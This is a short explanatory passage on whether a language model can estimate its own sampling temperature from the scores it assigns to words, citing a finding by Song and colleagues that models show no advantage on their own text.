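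A model could in principle estimate its sampling temperature better than an observer could, even though the temperature never enters the network. The model computes a score for every word it might have written, so it has information about how unlikely its choices were, and a run of unlikely choices indicates a high temperature. Another model would have to estimate those scores from its own, which would be different. If a model used this information, its reports would be more accurate for its own sentences than for sentences it didn't write, but Song and colleagues found no such advantage.
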